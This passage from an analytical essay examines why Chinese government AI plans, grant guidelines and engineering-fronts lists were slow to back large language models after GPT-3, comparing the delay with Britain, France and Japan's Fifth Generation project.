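The 2019 edition came closest to anticipating large language models. Its experts mentioned attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, but listed the high cost of training among the "basic defects" of neural networks. They suggested future work on models based on the brain, interpretability, learning from small samples, and security. The edition also covers hybrid-augmented intelligence under a separate heading, which includes Zheng Nanning's claim that machines can never completely replace people.

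The delay in citations explains only part of this. The transformer paper and BERT both came out within the period that the 2020 edition covered. More importantly, researchers recommended 16 of the 20 headings in the 2020 and 2021 editions, so they were not limited to what the citation data showed. They could also choose a very young subject, as they did with interpretable deep learning, which made the 2018 list with five core papers just as BERT was coming out. They seem to have chosen it because it addressed what they already thought was deep learning's main weakness.

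A list of ten headings for all of electronics, optics, communications and computing has to leave out most topics, so one omission would mean little. Five consecutive omissions are harder to excuse, especially the last. When the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2021) announced that year's edition in November, Huawei's language model PanGu-α had been public for seven months. The emerging areas the academy highlighted included quantum intelligent algorithms, a subject with only 11 core papers.

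The subject did reach the academy by another route. Wang Haifeng of Baidu, who sat on the 2017 plan's advisory committee, co-wrote a review for the academy's journal that went online in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT but almost four years after BERT. *Pre-Trained Language Models and Their Applications* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as a "paradigm shift" in language processing. Language specialists had long known this, so the failure was mostly in getting their view into documents that covered all of engineering. In the edition that the academy released in March 2026, the growing integration of AI with engineering comes first among four trends, according to Xinhua's *China unveils report highlighting 2025 global engineering fronts* (2026).

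### How long the correction took

The table counts calendar months from May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. This is a reasonable starting point because GPT-3 was the first clear public evidence that a very large language model could learn new tasks from a few examples. The exact gap between GPT-3 and the science ministry's first foundation-model task was about 26 and a half months. The table also includes two foreign governments for comparison.

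| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| CPM, the first large-scale Chinese pretrained model | December 2020 | 7 |
| PanGu-α, the first Chinese dense model with more parameters than GPT-3 | April 2021 | 11 |
| Chinese grant guidelines with no task on large language models | July 2021 | 14 |
| Training of BLOOM begins on a French public supercomputer | March 2022 | 22 |
| First Chinese central grant task for foundation models | August 2022 | 27 |
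| First Politburo statement promoting general AI | April 2023 | 35 |
| Britain announces £100 million for a foundation model taskforce | April 2023 | 35 |
| Detailed Chinese national policy for large models | August 2025 | 63 |

China's government was not slow to support large models compared with other governments. Its science ministry offered money for foundation models eight months before Britain announced its taskforce, even though Britain has strong AI researchers and an elected government that often talks about technology. France acted before the ministry, giving computing time worth about 3 million euros to BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers who used it to train a language model with 176 billion parameters. But China had already provided similar support through Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which supplied computing for PanGu-α.

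In both the French and Shenzhen examples, people who already wanted to train a large model got access to a public machine without a ministry having to write the task first. In the AI megaproject, by contrast, a method could get its own task only after a drafting group had recognised its importance.

A stricter test is how many chances officials missed. The July 2021 guidelines came out 14 months after GPT-3 and three months after PanGu-α. Adding one task on large language models then would have cut the delay by about half. The actual response was slow for a ministry whose drafters were supposed to be following the field, even if it was quick for a government.

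### Testing the usual lessons

This case supports the criticism that expert panels favour subjects that fit their existing theory, which is somewhat different from the common criticism that they favour established fields. The experts were willing to back new subjects, such as crowd intelligence in 2016 and interpretable deep learning in 2018, that fitted their theory of what AI lacked. Training ever larger networks on raw text did not fit that theory. Younger or bolder experts would not have helped much if they held the same theory. The panels might have done better with people who held a different one, provided that the organisers didn't then lose those people's answers by averaging them with everyone else's.

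One remedy would be to set aside money for topics on which experts disagree sharply. The ministry already had a suitable format. In *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议*, it offered 40 million yuan for up to eight projects led by young scientists, with at most 5 million each. At the prices assumed earlier, 5 million yuan would pay for about a third of a GPT-3 training run, which is more than enough to test whether a smaller model improves with scale.

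Numerical targets in research are often criticized for rewarding what people can already measure, and the criticism mostly fits the megaproject's detailed targets. But OpenAI's work on scaling was also heavily quantitative. A ministry could have asked a team to train language models of five sizes and report how fast the error fell, without setting a target for the error. The team would have had a definite task, and the ministry would have had evidence to use in its next round. The problem was setting targets for finished products, which the drafters had to imagine in advance. The State Council's financial targets did less damage because any method could meet them. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that even the plan's drafters might call its long-range targets educated guesses.

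It is often said that a broad enough list cannot fail. The engineering fronts show that it can, because fifty headings missed the most important development in the field. To credit a list with its successes, one also has to allow for luck. The 2040 study began with more than 900 candidates and ended with 110 core, 25 common and 21 disruptive technologies, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology System and Application of Technology Foresight*, report. If these three groups don't overlap, that makes 156 choices. Suppose that ten of the 900 turn out to be very important. Somebody who picked 156 at random would expect to include

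$$10 \times \frac{156}{900} \approx 1.7$$

of them. The experts should therefore get no credit for one or two successes, and quite a lot for six. This calculation leaves out technologies that never made the list of 900, which is where the worst misses would be.

Zhou and colleagues judge the exercise's effectiveness by how well it applied the method and what impact the results had. But a forecast can be wrong and still have a great deal of impact, as the 2017 plan did. They cite a Japanese study that revisited topics from Delphi surveys 20 years later. China could now do the same with the ministry's survey of 2003 to 2006.

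The last of the usual lessons is that governments should pay for general inputs, such as people and computers, because these keep their value when the forecast is wrong. Suppose that money spent on one method returns $V$ if that method succeeds and nothing otherwise, while money spent on general inputs returns $G$ in either case. Backing the method is the better choice only if its probability of success $p$ satisfies

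$$p > \frac{G}{V}$$

If backing the right method would return three times as much as funding general inputs such as computers, the ministry needs to be more than one-third confident in a method to justify backing it. Below that threshold, it does better to buy computers, even if it thinks that method is the most likely to succeed.

This lesson holds up best of the four, since Peng Cheng Laboratory's machines were used for language models. But an input is general only if people can use it for other purposes, which is hard when computing centres are scattered and their chips are incompatible. Someone also has to decide what to use general inputs for, as the GLM team found when it looked for a sponsor.

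### The comparison with Japan's Fifth Generation

Pan had treated Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning against putting hardware first, but it is also the obvious precedent for a state AI programme that bet on the wrong method. The trade ministry set up an institute in Tokyo in 1982 and staffed it largely with researchers on loan from Japan's computer companies. They used logic programming at every level, with a programming language that expressed logical rules, an operating system written in that kind of language, and special processors to run it.

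By 1992 they had built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly. But few customers had such programs, and ordinary workstations had improved so fast that special hardware no longer offered much advantage. The ministry gave the software away, paid for a short follow-on project, and then ended the effort.

The two programmes cost similar amounts before adjusting for inflation. Japan's government spent roughly $400 million over the ten years (Pan's figure of $850 million is about twice that), and the four known rounds of China's AI megaproject offered about 2.4 billion yuan, or some $360 million. But the Japanese project was a single design based on logic programming. If the researchers had given that up in 1987, they would have lost the language, the operating system and the purpose of the processors. China's ministry had spread its money over 75 separate tasks, so it could add one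 on foundation models in 2022 without cancelling the rest. Its researchers also mostly used graphics processors, which can train both face recognisers and language models.

The Chinese companies that adapted are better compared with the Japanese companies that supported the Fifth Generation project than with the project itself, which could not adapt. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent researchers to the project while continuing to sell ordinary computers, and they survived its end without much trouble. Like Baidu and Alibaba, they had their own revenue and had never staked their business on the government's forecast.

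The more important difference is that the Japanese researchers had no clearly working alternative to switch to in 1992. Neural networks existed, but the computers of the time were far too slow to train one on anything like the text that GPT-3 used, and most of that text wasn't online yet. Chinese executives had ChatGPT to follow after November 2022, so the speed of China's recovery doesn't show that its companies or the state would have found a better approach on their own, as the Japanese researchers would have had to.

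### One miss, and a plan that was also a signal

A single miss is weak evidence about how well a government forecasts. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that China's forecasters are right 80 per cent of the time and that they are right half the time. One miss, on a forecast chosen at random, should raise the probability of the less flattering view from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.71$$

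and even that is too much here, because nobody chose this case at random. People write about it because the miss was spectacular. China's government also backed solar panels, electric cars and 5G, which went far better, and an account of those would make its planners look wise. The episode is more useful for seeing how a forecast went wrong, since the grant guidelines and yearly lists record the steps, than for estimating how often forecasts do.

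The other serious objection is that the plan was never mainly a forecast. China's State Council uses such documents to tell ministries, provinces and banks what the leadership cares about, and they compete to respond. DigiChina recalls that its translators disagreed in 2017 over whether the plan was a legacy of central planning that was "not a moonshot", a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its authors, or a detailed plan that might help China to overtake the United States. The technical details matter very much only if the last reading is right.

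The response of local governments supports the idea that the plan served as a signal. Within about seven months of its release, Triolo and Goodrich listed AI policies from Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan, and initial documents from provinces including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Liaoning. One development zone in Wuhan promised a fund of 200 million yuan a year, more than a third of what the whole megaproject offered in 2021. Some of this was for show. Beijing, for example, announced an AI park in its Mentougou district that didn't appear to have much money behind it. A strong response was not guaranteed, since earlier national drives for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013 had seemed to fade.

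The plan did well as a signal. Its basic message, that AI would be enormously important by 2030 and that China should prepare, was right, and it came when many governments had no AI strategy.

But this defence doesn't cover the five directions, because a plan meant only as a signal didn't need to specify kinds of AI. The State Council did specify them, and most of the local plans that Triolo and Goodrich describe echoed the national themes and priorities. Whatever the leadership intended, researchers applying to the AI megaproject had to take the directions literally.

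Chinese foresight also combines the two purposes deliberately. Yuan writes that foresight should produce priorities that reflect "the will of the state", and that reaching a consensus reduces resistance to new technology. These aims are reasonable for a government that wants people to act together, but they make forecasts worse. Officials mobilising a country need a confident message that stays the same for years, while forecasters should admit doubts and change the message whenever the evidence changes. If the State Council had given each direction a one-in-five chance of being the main route to capable AI, its forecast would have been more honest, but provincial governors would have had much less idea what to fund.

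The State Council could have set only the national goal in the plan and left the technical directions to the ministry's project guidelines, which experts redrafted for each round. Instead, the plan set the directions too, and the guidelines carried them forward. Even the August 2022 guidelines, the first to include foundation models, opened with a commitment to keep working on the same five directions.
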